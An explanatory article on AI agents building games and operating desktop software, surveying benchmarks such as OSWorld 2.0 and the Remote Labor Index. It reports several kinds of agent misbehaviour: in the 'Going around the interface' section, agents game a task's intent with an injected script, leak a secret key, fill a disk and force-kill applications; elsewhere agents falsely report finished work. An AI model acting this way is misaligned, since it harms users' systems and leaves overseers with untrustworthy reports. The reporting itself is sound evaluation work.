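# Can AI systems operate software end to end and program a complete game from scratch?

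## What operating software end to end means

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly reads the state of a computer, takes an action and sees the result. Operating software end to end means that the agent receives a goal and carries it through to a finished product, without anyone supplying the steps in between. If the goal is "Make a small platform game about a fox", the agent has to decide which programs to use, which files to create and in what order to work. It also has to download any missing tools, operate each program and combine the outputs into a game that runs.

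Researchers have started to test this ability by having AI systems build complete video games. *GameCraft-Bench* (Luo, Wang et al., 2026) describes the task as a mapping, (s, E) → G, where s specifies what the player should experience, E is the environment the agent works in (the tools, the files and the software that runs the game), and G is the game. G succeeds if it launches in E and its responses to a player's actions realise s. The second condition is much harder to check, and most disputes about whether an agent "can make a game" are about how someone checked it.

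### Early attempts

OpenAI released its Universe platform in December 2016, as Clark announced in *Import AI* (2016). According to the project page for OpenAI's *Universe*, the first release held over 1,000 environments, including Atari games, Flash games and browser tasks. In each, an agent received screen pixels and sent back key presses and mouse events. The browser tasks came from a sister project, described in *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017). Crowdworkers wrote questions and demonstrated the answers on real websites, and the researchers then trained agents to imitate the demonstrations and to learn from a reward for success. The agents managed a range of these tasks, but Andrej Karpathy, who worked on both projects, later told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that the work came "way too early". An agent that presses keys more or less at random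 almost never gets a reward to learn from. By his account, developers went on to build language models first and then trained computer-using agents on top of them.

The start-up Adept took that approach with *ACT-1* (2022), a model that clicked, typed and scrolled in a web browser through a Chrome extension. Adept said it aimed to train a model to use every software tool in existence, but its announcement included only sped-up demonstration videos and no success rates. Two years later, Amazon hired the company's leaders and licensed its agent technology, as Bloomberg reported in *Amazon Hires Top Executives From AI Startup Adept for AGI Team* (2024). *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) did report success rates. It set 369 tasks on a real Ubuntu desktop, with programs such as LibreOffice, GIMP and Chrome, and used scripts to check the outcome of each. People completed about 72% of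 the tasks and the best model completed 12%. Those figures are now out of date, and the benchmark's successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), consists of professional workflows that take hundreds of steps.

### The agent loop, from an empty folder to a first playtest

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the mechanism for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model only produces text, and a program around it, called the harness, does everything else. The harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, a note about the current folder and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a final message or a tool call, which is a request for one action, such as a shell command, a file edit or a click. The harness carries out the action, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model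 responds without a tool call.

Suppose an agent is asked to make a small platform game in which a fox jumps over gaps, collects coins and reaches a flag. The agent has an empty folder and a copy of Godot, a free game engine. An engine turns scripts, scenes and art into a running game by drawing the picture, detecting collisions, playing the sounds and passing key presses to the scripts. People mostly use it through an editor, a graphical program for placing objects and adjusting animations. In Godot, every element of a game is a node, and the nodes form a tree.

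1. Planning. The model expands one sentence into a list of requirements (Codex has a built-in tool for keeping such a plan). The sentence leaves most decisions open, for instance what happens when the fox falls into a gap. If a requirement drops out here it may never come back, because the agent's later checks tend to follow its own list.

2. Looking around. The first commands list the folder and ask for the engine's version. The engine may be missing, or it may be a newer version than the one whose syntax dominates the model's training data.

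3. Getting assets. The fox needs pictures for standing, running and jumping, and the game needs ground tiles, a coin and some sounds. The agent can download a free pack, call an image generator or draw coloured rectangles in code. Chi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *GameDevBench*, found that agents frequently pick the wrong pictures out of a sheet of sprites, say a walking motion where the task needed an attack. Rectangles avoid that problem, at a price: Luo and colleagues told the people writing their scoring rubrics to give at most half credit to features built mainly from raw shapes.

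4. Building. The agent writes a script that moves the fox, gives the fox a collider (the invisible shape the engine uses to detect contact) and places the coins. It also has to connect signals, the messages that nodes emit when something happens, such as the fox touching a coin. Chi and colleagues saw agents attach nodes at the wrong level of the tree and leave out signals. A coin with no signal sits there, looks fine and never gets collected.

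5. Running. The agent starts the game from the command line and reads the log. The loop is at its best here, since an error message usually names a file and a line and goes straight back into the prompt. The missing coin signal, unfortunately, produces no error at all.

6. Playtesting. The agent sends key presses to the running game and looks at screenshots. Perhaps the fox sinks into the floor, or the second gap is wider than the fox can jump. Each discovery leads back to more building, provided that the agent looked at the right moment.

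7. Stopping. The loop ends when the model writes a message in place of a tool call. Nothing in the loop tests whether the message is true. An agent can report a finished game after a run in which it saw only the title screen.

### Clicking and typing

The agent above never opened Godot's editor, though it could have. An agent that works through the graphical interface (the windows, menus and buttons a person uses) receives a screenshot and responds with an action, such as a click at position (300, 540). In the first OSWorld paper, Xie and colleagues traced many failures to this way of acting: models clicked the wrong coordinates, repeated the same action and handled unexpected windows poorly. Working this way is also slow, since placing forty platforms in a level can take forty mouse drags, while an agent that works through commands and code can write all forty into a text file with one tool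 call.

Most game-building agents therefore work by typing. Chi and colleagues chose command-line harnesses because these can read code, images and other asset files directly. They chose Godot partly because a Godot project can be all text, apart from assets such as pictures. Luo and colleagues add that Godot can run "headless", without opening a window, which makes it practical to launch and test games automatically.

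How much an agent can do by typing depends on the engine. *From Code to Playable Systems* (2026) distinguishes Defold, Godot and Roblox Studio, where a game is mostly scripts on a tree of objects, from Unity and Unreal Engine, where much of it sits in imported assets and in data that the editor saves. Unreal also uses binary files, which a text editor cannot sensibly change. Where editing text is not enough, an agent has to write scripts that drive the editor, or click. An agent that only types also cannot see its work unless the harness supplies pictures, so Chi and colleagues gave some of their agents a tool for taking screenshots of the editor, along with instructions for recording the game on video.

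If the question is whether an agent can produce a working game, it hardly matters whether the agent uses the editor, though one might object that an agent that never does has not operated the software. Using the graphical interface matters a good deal for programs with no usable command interface, and success at writing a Godot game as text is weak evidence that an agent can operate those programs. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a system that combines the two approaches. It clicks and drags on a desktop and has a separate role that runs shell commands on the same machine.

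### Running out of room

Every pass through the loop makes the prompt longer, and each model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens (the units of text it reads and writes) for a single call. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one turn. If each call adds 1,000 tokens, the prompt holds 300,000 tokens after 300 calls. Because the harness resends the whole history every time, it has by then sent about 45 million tokens in total. The data sent grows with the square of the number of calls. With caching, the provider can reuse earlier work as long as the new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, so the amount of computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of calls.

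Caching doesn't reduce how much of the context window a conversation fills, so Codex also uses compaction. Once the conversation passes a threshold, the harness replaces it with a much shorter stand-in. In an early version, the user had to trigger compaction and the model wrote a plain summary. Codex now compacts automatically, and the stand-in includes an encrypted item meant to preserve more of the model's understanding of the conversation than a summary would. Compaction still loses some details. For example, a summary might keep "the fox can jump" but drop the fact that the agent tuned the jump to clear the second gap. An hour later, the agent might lower the jump to make the coins harder to reach, which could leave the fox unable to cross the gap. To guard against this, the agent can reread a design document on disk that specifies the game's rules, content and controls.

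A sub-agent is another way to save room in the main agent's context. The main agent starts a second loop with a fresh context, gives it one job and gets back only the result. A sub-agent that looks for fox pictures might read thirty web pages and return a single file path. But it starts with only the information the main agent gives it, so it may return 16-pixel art for a level laid out in 32-pixel tiles.

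### Why a complete game is a hard test

The parts of a game depend on each other in ways no single file shows. Changing the height of a jump changes which levels a player can finish, and resizing a picture can misalign it with its collider. Luo and colleagues list faults that stay hidden until somebody plays, including dead controls, enemies that never move and goals the player cannot reach. Code review catches some of these, but it will not reveal that the text is unreadable against the background or that the third level is tedious.

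A game also keeps running while the model generates its next action. OpenAI warned users of Universe that an agent could take no "thinking breaks", and a language model that needs several seconds per action has the same problem in a platform game, where the fox falls into the gap before the model outputs the jump. Agents avoid this by scripting the key presses in advance. *GameCraft-Bench* requires the agent to submit such timed recordings with its game, and the verifier replays them and samples two frames per second. A half-second jump appears in about one frame, which is enough to show that the fox jumped but not whether jumping feels good to the player.

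Games may also be an easy test. A new game doesn't have to accommodate existing users or old code. Small platform games are also common in programming tutorials, so a model has probably been trained on many of them. A working fox game is therefore weaker evidence of a model's ability than a working game of an unfamiliar kind.

Playing a game, rebuilding a known game and designing a new one are different tasks. Chess and Go programs became famous for playing games, where the rules already exist and the score determines who won. Rebuilding a known game requires writing software, but the original defines how it should behave, and copies of its code may be in the training data. Designing a new game requires deciding what the rules should be and whether anyone would enjoy them, with no original to compare against. Most benchmark tasks fall somewhere between rebuilding and designing, because a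 person has written the specification and the agent has to implement it. Luo and colleagues state that their scores do not measure whether a game is fun.

### Four ways to score the same game

For example, an evaluator might have ten checks for the fox game. One agent makes a good-looking game that passes nine but fails the tenth, because touching the flag does not end the level. Another agent's game is only grey blocks on a grey background, but it passes all ten. The numbers below are invented.

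| Measure | Handsome game, broken flag | Grey game, all checks pass |
|---|---|---|
| Binary completion | 0% | 100% |
| Partial score | 90% | 100% |
| Model judge | 59% | 43% |
| Human preference | wins 7 of 10 pairs | wins 3 of 10 pairs |

Binary completion is the share of tasks in which every check passes, so a game that looks good but fails one check counts as a failure. Partial score is the average share of checks passed per task. An agent that passes 90% of the checks in every task would have a partial score of 90% but a binary completion of zero, because it would not have finished any game.

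A model judge is a second AI model that examines the product and scores it against a rubric. Luo and colleagues weight mechanics at 0.15, depth of content at 0.35, visual clarity at 0.15 and art at 0.35. If the judge gives the handsome game 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6 in that order, the total is 0.12 + 0.14 + 0.12 + 0.21 = 0.59. A game that fails to launch scores zero. When they gave their judge the same evidence ten times, its scores barely changed, so it was consistent but not necessarily accurate. On a small sample of games from three genres, it gave an average score of 26.0, compared with 22.7 from human markers, and the gap was almost nine points for idle games (games that largely play themselves).

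In a human preference test, players try two games without knowing who made them and pick the one they prefer. The Bradley–Terry model uses many such choices to estimate each system's strength, where a system of strength a beats one of strength b with probability a/(a + b). Seven wins in ten suggest a strength ratio of 7 to 3. But if the two games were equally good, the first would still win seven or more times in about 17% of such tests, so a reliable comparison needs far more than ten votes. The strengths are also only relative, so the best of several bad games still ranks first.

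*CraftBench-UE* (2026) compares several benchmarks and finds that some rely on tests inside the engine, while others combine automated play with a model's opinion of quality. It cautions against treating their results as interchangeable. The checks can also be wrong, so *From Code to Playable Systems* calibrates the scoring for every task on a reference game and deliberately broken variants of it. A check that passes a broken variant needs fixing before anyone uses it to grade an agent.

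## Operating desktop applications: OSWorld 2.0

By August 2026, agents were outscoring people on the original OSWorld. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the specialised system Intelligence-Indeed Agent at 90.2%, while people in the first OSWorld paper completed about 72% of the tasks. The comparison is rough because OSWorld-Verified is the OSWorld team's later version of the benchmark. A bigger problem is that a typical task takes a person about two minutes, so the scores provide little evidence about whether agents can complete whole projects.

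In June 2026, XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong and its collaborators released *OSWorld 2.0*, a successor to OSWorld with much longer tasks. Each of its 108 tasks starts with a general request and ends with a finished piece of work, such as a submitted form, an edited video or a 3D model. A skilled person needs about 1.6 hours for the median task. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the models tested, averaged 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 steps on the original benchmark.

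### How a task works

The agent works on a real Ubuntu desktop, which it sees through screenshots. Each desktop comes with files, open documents, browser tabs, old messages and account records that belong to one consistent fictional user. Much of the information the agent needs is in this material rather than in the request.

The lab also built 31 websites that imitate services such as email, banking and team chat. Live websites change their layout and block bots, which makes measurements hard to repeat. The original benchmark had a similar problem, and Xie and colleagues now let evaluators leave out eight Google Drive tasks because network changes can break them during setup, before the agent starts.

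Ten tasks change while the agent is working. For example, a chat message might arrive that alters a budget or approves a particular purchase. Six tasks test whether the agent asks for missing information that only the user can provide. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older Anthropic model, plays the user and answers only from the facts the lab has given it for that task. The paper features both kinds of task prominently, although there are few of them.

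When the agent finishes or uses up its 500 steps, scripts compare the final state of the machine with a list of checkpoints, an average of about 27 per task. The agent can reach them in any order. Code does most of the checking, but a model judge determines 11.5% of the total score, and at most half of the score on any one task. It assesses matters such as whether an email suits its context. As part of the quality checks, two annotators had to complete each task, so every task is possible for a person.

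It's less clear how closely the tasks resemble professional work. About 90% came from lab-trained annotators who learned the software from tutorials, official documentation and their own experiments. Interviews with practitioners produced good tasks but cost too much at scale. The human times also come from two annotators per task, and an accountant might finish the accounting tasks faster.

### An expense claim in 493 steps

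In one task, the user has attended the AI conference NeurIPS and given a talk at Stanford, and wants to claim back the registration fee, flights and hotels. The request gives no amounts, but it mentions an email inbox (MailHub), a bank account (VaultBank), some files on the desktop, a guideline for the claims portal (ExpenseFlow) and an earlier report with the user's personal details. The lab published the main steps of one attempt.

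- Steps 1 to 9: The agent finds the guideline open in LibreOffice Writer and scrolls to the account codes. Conference airfare goes under 10120 and the subsistence allowance under 10148. The agent can't guess these codes, and it won't need them until almost 300 steps later.
- Steps 10 to 102: The agent goes through the inbox, which holds the conference registration, two Cathay Pacific itineraries and two Airbnb receipts. One receipt lists four nights at $461.50 each, a subtotal of $1,846.00, a service fee of $260.61 and taxes of $247.38. The claim needs the total, $2,353.99.
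- Step 139: The agent opens the earlier report to get the employee number and cost centre, which appear nowhere else.
- Step 249: It filters the bank transactions by travel and compares two flight payments and two Airbnb payments with the receipts.
- Step 274: It writes and runs a Python script that assembles three Word documents, with screenshots of the evidence inside.
- Steps 290 to 492: It fills in the form, enters five expense lines, attaches the documents, selects an approver and submits the claim.

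The portal accepted the claim and issued a report number. The attempt earned a partial score of 0.76 because the agent made mistakes about the location for the daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments. Under binary completion, it counts as a failure and scores zero. That score is defensible, since an accounts department might well send such a claim back. But correcting the claim would be much less work for the user than starting again.

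The task also includes a new email that changes the claim partway through, and an inconsistency that the agent should raise with the user. The published steps don't show how the agent dealt with either.

### Scores at launch

The lab gave each model up to 500 steps per task. Some agents could batch their actions, making several tool calls before looking at the screen again.

| Model | Binary completion | Partial score | Cost per task | Output tokens per task |
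|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 | 224,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 | 150,000 |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 | 37,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 | 186,000 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | $7 | 63,000 |

Dividing cost by completion rate gives about $350 per completed task for Opus 4.8 and about $200 for GPT-5.5. The actual cost would be higher because someone has to check which tasks the agent completed.

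Allowing more steps raised partial scores much more than completion rates. Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, lists results for lower step limits on its *OSWorld 2.0* page. Raising Opus 4.7's limit from 300 to 500 steps increased its partial score from 39.8% to 49.1%, but its binary completion rate only from 13.0% to 13.9%. GPT-5.5 completed 13% of tasks at limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps.

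### Why the old and new scores are so far apart

Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, about four times its completion rate on OSWorld 2.0. A simple explanation may be that small errors compound. An agent that gets each requirement right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would complete 0.95³ = 86% of tasks with three requirements and 0.95²⁷ = 25% of tasks with 27. Both figures are close to Opus 4.8's actual scores.

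But such an agent would have a partial score of 95%, and Opus 4.8 scored 54.8%, so its failures must cluster in certain tasks. Excluding the tasks it completed, its average score was (54.8 − 20.6) / (100 − 20.6) = 43%. On average, an unfinished task was therefore less than half done, unlike the expense claim, which had a few wrong details. Presumably the requirements depend on each other, so that one misread rule or missing document early on makes the agent fail many later checkpoints.

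The way the tasks distribute information probably contributes to the gap. About 65% require at least two applications or services, and 40% require the agent to infer something unstated. The mid-task messages and the simulated user can't explain much of the gap, because few tasks use them.

Task length clearly affects how often models succeed. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the models in that comparison completed more than 10% of tasks taking 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any longer task.

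But some tasks that are quick for people are hard for agents too. Of the tasks that people finish in under half an hour, 44% were hard for agents, which the lab defines as an average partial score below 0.3, and only 11% were easy. In one of the hard tasks, an advertisement drifts across a hotel-booking page. A person can close it easily, but by the time an agent has taken a screenshot, located the close button and clicked, the button has moved. The lab concludes that time horizons from software tasks, which relate an agent's success mainly to how long people take, apply only partly to computer use in general.

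Some of the gap may also exist because developers have had since 2024 to train agents on short desktop tasks, while the new tasks had only just appeared when the lab ran its tests.

### Where the agents went wrong

XLANG Lab read through the runs and found that the agents could usually click, type and write code well enough, but had more trouble keeping track of the task. They dropped stated requirements, such as a file format or a naming rule. They also sometimes lost facts from early in a run before producing the result, because they had stored those facts only in their own condensed reasoning.

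One task asks the agent to fill in purchase orders under rules a manager posted in a team chat. While the agent works, new messages change the budget and the permitted vendors. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet in order but missed a late approval involving Salesforce. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying XML directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below.

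Agents also guessed or carried on when they should have asked. In a visa application, the financial certificate on file showed too little money. Opus 4.7 noticed, asked the user, received a corrected certificate for $18,000 and submitted the form. In weaker runs, the agent submitted the form with the evidence missing.

Agents spent little effort fixing their mistakes. When the lab categorised their activity, error recovery and repair together took less than 7% of every model's budget. Checking results took almost 10%, and making sense of the screen took 15.5%. Agents sometimes noticed a problem and submitted the work anyway. The lab expects large gains from more self-repair. This seems plausible, but the lab didn't test it, and a larger budget wouldn't help an agent repair an error it doesn't recognise.

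The lab also ranks the agents' weaknesses by judging, for each run, whether the agent reached an obstacle and failed because of it. It concludes that agents do worst when they have to recover unstated facts, track many items, resolve conflicting information or keep up with changes. The raw scores don't show the same pattern. Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 52.5% on tasks that involve tracking many items, slightly above its overall 49.1%. It completed three of the ten tasks with mid-task changes, compared with 14% of all tasks. Its lowest partial scores were on moving interfaces (36.1%) and following tutorials (43.2%). The lab warns that raw scores mix several causes of failure, and ten tasks are very few, but the individual cases are still better evidence than the ranking.

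#### Making a part in FreeCAD

In the task closest to making game assets, the agent had to model a metal support bracket in FreeCAD, a 3D design program, from an engineering drawing and a reference picture. The agent studied the drawing, wrote a Python script in FreeCAD's console, then compared the model with the picture and rewrote the script twice. After 202 steps, the bracket was recognisable, with mostly correct holes and overall dimensions, but the main cylinder had the wrong diameter and the slots were inaccurate. The score was 0.35. Those errors could be acceptable in a game prop but not in an engineering part, so the score may understate how useful the same skill would be in a game.

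Models have since improved at related work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a test in which the model sees pictures of an industrial part from several angles and writes code that recreates it. The score is the volume shared by the original and the recreation, divided by the volume they cover together. Fable 5.1 scored 0.437 when it only wrote code, and 0.843 when it could also run programs and crop images. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to the model looking at its intermediate results. Running the code also reveals programming errors, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain comes from looking.

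#### Going around the interface

Across 216 runs of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the lab saw the agents bypass the visible interface in about a third of tasks and extract an application's hidden state in about 14%. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its budget on code, files and programming interfaces, while Opus 4.7 put about 37% of its effort into code and the same share into the graphical interface.

An agent can use a shortcut to pass a task without showing the skill the task was meant to measure. One task asks the agent to reach a certain score in Chrome's built-in dinosaur game, where the player has to jump over obstacles in time. GPT-5.5 passed by injecting a script into the page that read the pixels and pressed the keys. The script was clever, and it would be good enough for someone who only wants the score. But the result does not show whether the model can play the game from screenshots, which an agent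 may need to do when it tests a game it has made.

Some agents also did damage. One pushed a project to GitLab, a site for sharing code, with a secret access key still in a settings file. Another saw that the machine had about 398 MB of disk space left, downloaded 372 MB of audio files anyway and filled the disk. A third repeatedly killed LibreOffice after an unexpected prompt appeared, ignoring the program's warnings about document recovery.

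### Scores since June

By September 2026 the best published completion rate had doubled. Anthropic reported 41.7% binary completion and a partial score of 77.9% for Fable 5.1, averaged over five runs. In the same week, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 72.6% for the model of that name. The two companies' headline scores aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's is a partial score on the offline subset, the tasks that work without internet access, and OpenAI published no binary figure.

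The scores for Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6.1 Sol, Muse Spark 1.3 and Sai in the table below come from Steel.dev, which compiles published scores and notes how each developer obtained them.

| System | Who ran the test | Tasks | Binary completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab | Full set, June release | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Sai | Simular | Release not stated | 28.25% | 73.0% |
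| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel | Release not stated | 31.43% | 68.31% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | August release | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Full set, August release with fixes | 39.6% | 75.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | Full set, August release with fixes | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Offline subset | – | 65.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Offline subset | – | 69.2% |
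| Claude Opus 5 | XLANG Lab | Offline subset | – | 70.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI, as listed by Steel.dev | Offline subset | – | 70.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Offline subset | – | 72.6% |

The ranking of systems can change with the measure used. Sai, an agent from the company Simular, is six points ahead of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 on partial score but almost four points behind on binary completion. Steel.dev ranks systems by partial score because that measure separates them better, while Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, charts binary accuracy. Binary completion is the relevant figure for someone who wants to hand over a job and not look at it again. Partial scores are a better guide to how much work would be left for a person.

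Small differences in the table don't mean much. Fable 5.1's lead over Opus 5 in binary completion is about two tasks out of 108. Google's figure is the best of three runs, and OpenAI's is the maximum over several levels of reasoning effort, both of which raise the score.

In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, making the newer model both faster and more successful.

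Few of these results are independent of the people who built the models or the benchmark. According to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), the official board did not change between 25 June and 3 September, although OpenAI cites that board as the source of the offline score for Opus 5. Snorkel's run is independent of Anthropic, but Snorkel is a partner in the benchmark.

Snorkel's page for *OSWorld 2.0* lists another run of Opus 5 at the same maximum effort, with 44.33% binary completion and a partial score of 77.67%. It doesn't explain why the two runs' scores differ. Neither binary figure corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 108. The lower one matches 33 out of 105 and the higher one 43 out of 97, so the runs may have left out different tasks, though this is a guess from the arithmetic. If so, part of the 13-point gap could come from which tasks were missing.

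Some newer models have no score in the table. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, at a launch on 17 November, OpenAI compared its new Astra with Claude Fable 5.2 on a different benchmark, Agents' Last Exam. Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher on partial credit, at about 5% of Fable's estimated cost per task. This is weaker evidence about operating desktop programs because, according to XLANG Lab, only 34% of that benchmark's public tasks have graphical software as the main tool.

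### When the scoring is wrong

Long tasks are hard to mark, and the checking scripts can be too strict or too lenient. In the visa application, Opus 4.7 did what the task asked but lost marks because the script rejected an acceptable form of an answer. The lab also gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route but has a script that checks only the waypoints, so an agent could submit a driving route and pass. The lab searched for such loopholes before release by reading runs and having coding agents attack the scripts.

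Evaluators kept finding faults in the benchmark after its release. XLANG Lab revised the tasks in August and then issued further fixes, and Anthropic also applied corrections to task setup and grading that it had reported to the lab. When Anthropic reran its older models under the new conditions, Opus 5's partial score rose to 75.4% and Fable 5's to 72.9%, from the 70.6% and 66.1% that Steel.dev lists. Both gains are larger than Fable 5.1's lead over Opus 5. OpenAI used the official settings for the Claude models in its own comparison and left Fable 5.1's score blank.

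A developer that studies its own model's failures is likely to find checks that are too strict but has less reason to look for checks that are too lenient, so its corrections may raise scores more than a neutral review would. One rule works against Anthropic, because Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored zero on any task that a safety filter interrupted.

The progress since June is still too large for grading alone to explain. Before the August changes, Anthropic reported 55.7% for Opus 4.8 and 70.6% for Opus 5, a difference of about 15 points between successive models. XLANG Lab's own run of Opus 4.8 scored 54.8%, close to Anthropic's figure.

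### Installing software and working on other systems

Most of the programs in these tasks are already installed when the agent starts. An agent that builds a game from scratch may first have to install a game engine and get it running. OpenAI claims that Astra "can help you autonomously install and test software" and can troubleshoot problems that appear on screen, but it gives no success rate for this.

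The nearest figure on OpenAI's page is for Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of software-engineering tasks that agents do by typing commands, as they would to install most tools. Astra scored 57.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 37.3%. On Snorkel's list of benchmarks, a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, leads with 64.8%. These scores cover software engineering in general, so a model could do well on them and still be poor at setting up an unfamiliar program. Installation also depends on the state of the machine, including its free disk space. A game engine and a few asset packs can easily take up more space than the audio files that filled one agent's disk.

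All of the OSWorld tests run on Ubuntu, while many people build games on Windows or a Mac and release them on phones. *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* (Ellis, 2026) describes a benchmark from November that tests long tasks on live systems across Windows, Ubuntu, macOS, iOS, Android and the web. Hui Shen and colleagues, who built the benchmark, found that agents fell well short of people on long tasks and did not perform reliably across platforms. A good score on Ubuntu is therefore weak evidence that the same agent could build a game on Windows and then test it on a phone.

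## Completing paid freelance projects: the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on jobs that freelancers had already done, mostly for paying clients, whereas annotators wrote most of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks for that benchmark. The Center for AI Safety, a research group that warns of risks from AI, and the data company Scale AI released the index in October 2025. An agent gets the client's instructions and files and has to deliver work that a client would accept. In the first tests, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By November 2026, the best score was 41.3%.

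### The projects

Scale AI says it chose freelance work because each project is self-contained, with a clear brief, a price and something to deliver. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers on the marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After several rounds of review and a few dozen additions from other sources, they had 240 projects. Each consists of a brief describing the job, a folder of input files and the human professional's finished work.

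The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The means are higher, at 28.9 hours and about $633, because a few projects were very large (up to 450 hours and up to $22,500). The professionals reported these numbers themselves, and some prices are estimates of a fair fee rather than actual payments.

The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including animation, architecture, audio and game development. The researchers left out content writing because AI systems could already do many of those jobs, and this exclusion lowers the scores. They also left out work that requires a team or conversations with the client, which may well be harder for an agent, so excluding it may raise the scores.

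Evaluators view all the work in a web-based program, so a game has to run in a browser. One client, for example, wanted a Unity game, exported to a web page, with planets, weapons, a polished interface, sound and commented code.

### What a reasonable client would accept

An evaluator reads the brief, opens the human's work and the agent's, and scores the agent's from 1 to 3. A 1 means a reasonable client would reject it. A 2 means the client would accept it and it satisfies the brief as well as the human's version does. A 3 means it is also better overall than the human's version. Three people judge each project independently, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that score 2 or 3.

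Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics for each project, but found that work could satisfy a rubric and still fall short of professional standards. The person writing a rubric has to anticipate every important fault, and a client can reject a game for one that nobody listed, such as menus that look like a beginner's work. But evaluators don't penalise an agent for leaving out a minor feature if the freelancer also left it out and the client accepted the work.

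Evaluators had up to 20 minutes per project and could stop as soon as they found a critical flaw. They took 11.4 minutes on average, which is long enough to notice controls that don't work but probably not to find out whether a game gets tedious after an hour. The researchers expect evaluation to take longer as the agents' work improves.

The Remote Labor Index also reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because evaluators easily agree when nearly all the work is bad. Two people who each rejected 97% of the projects at random would agree about 94% of the time. The audits are better evidence. The researchers rechecked every accepted piece of work by hand, and two of them re-evaluated a random sample of 50 projects and found none that the evaluators had wrongly rejected.

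Only ten of the projects are public, and the other 230 are private to keep them out of training data. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Not enough info" in its *Remote Labor Index* entry.

#### An AI judge was too generous

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the researchers also built an AI judge that opens both versions and decides whether a client would accept the agent's. They tuned it on older models until its overall acceptance rate matched that of human evaluators, about 3%. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026, the judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.25% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%.

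A bathroom design shows how such a mistake can happen. The client wanted realistic pictures of the redesigned room. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed and had no textures. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to discover this, and the judge can't reliably operate the software. The judge still ranked the AI models in roughly the right order, so an AI judge may be good enough for comparing agents that make games, but it is much less reliable for deciding whether a particular game is finished.

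### A game called Mega Merge

Mazeika and colleagues published one game brief in full, but not an agent's attempt at it. The client wants a browser game in the style of the Watermelon Game, a puzzle in which the player drops objects into a box and two identical objects merge into a larger one. The goal is to score as many points as possible before the box fills up. The table lists some of the client's requirements and what it would take to check them.

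| Requirement | How to check it |
|---|---|
| All files together are under 5 MB | Measure the folder with a script |
| Identical objects merge into the next level | Automated play |
| A marker shows where the next object will fall | Look at a screenshot |
| Objects fall naturally and bounce slightly | Watch the game run |
| Mouse and touch controls work on computers and phones | Try it on several devices |
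| The music is relaxing and the merging sound is satisfying | Listen |
| The game has unique mechanics of its own | Compare it with the Watermelon Game |

Much of the code is simple. The brief suggests matter.js, a library that handles falling and collisions. The merging rule takes only a few lines, which delete two identical objects when they touch and create the next object halfway between them. But the new object is larger than the old ones, so in a crowded box it may overlap its neighbours. The physics library would then push them apart, perhaps hard enough to throw one out of the box. An agent that tests the game by dropping five objects would not fill the box enough to see this problem.

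The last requirement in the table is a design problem. An agent that copied the Watermelon Game perfectly could pass almost every other check and still not deliver what the client ordered.

Mazeika and colleagues saw agents make working web games with graphics below professional standards. They also found that many failures occurred because agents couldn't check their work and fix mistakes, especially in interactive work such as game development. Neither the paper nor the July update gives an automation rate for games alone, so we can't tell from the overall scores how often a client would accept an agent's game.

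### How the first agents failed

At launch, Manus, an agent from the company Butterfly Effect, had the highest automation rate. It completed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed five each, and GPT-5 completed four. Manus's six projects were worth $1,720 out of a total of $143,991.

The researchers sorted the evaluators' comments from about 400 evaluations into four kinds of problem. One piece of work could have several.

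| Problem | Share of the agents' work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of basic shapes |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | An eight-second video instead of eight minutes |
| Corrupted files | 17.6% | Empty files or unusable formats |
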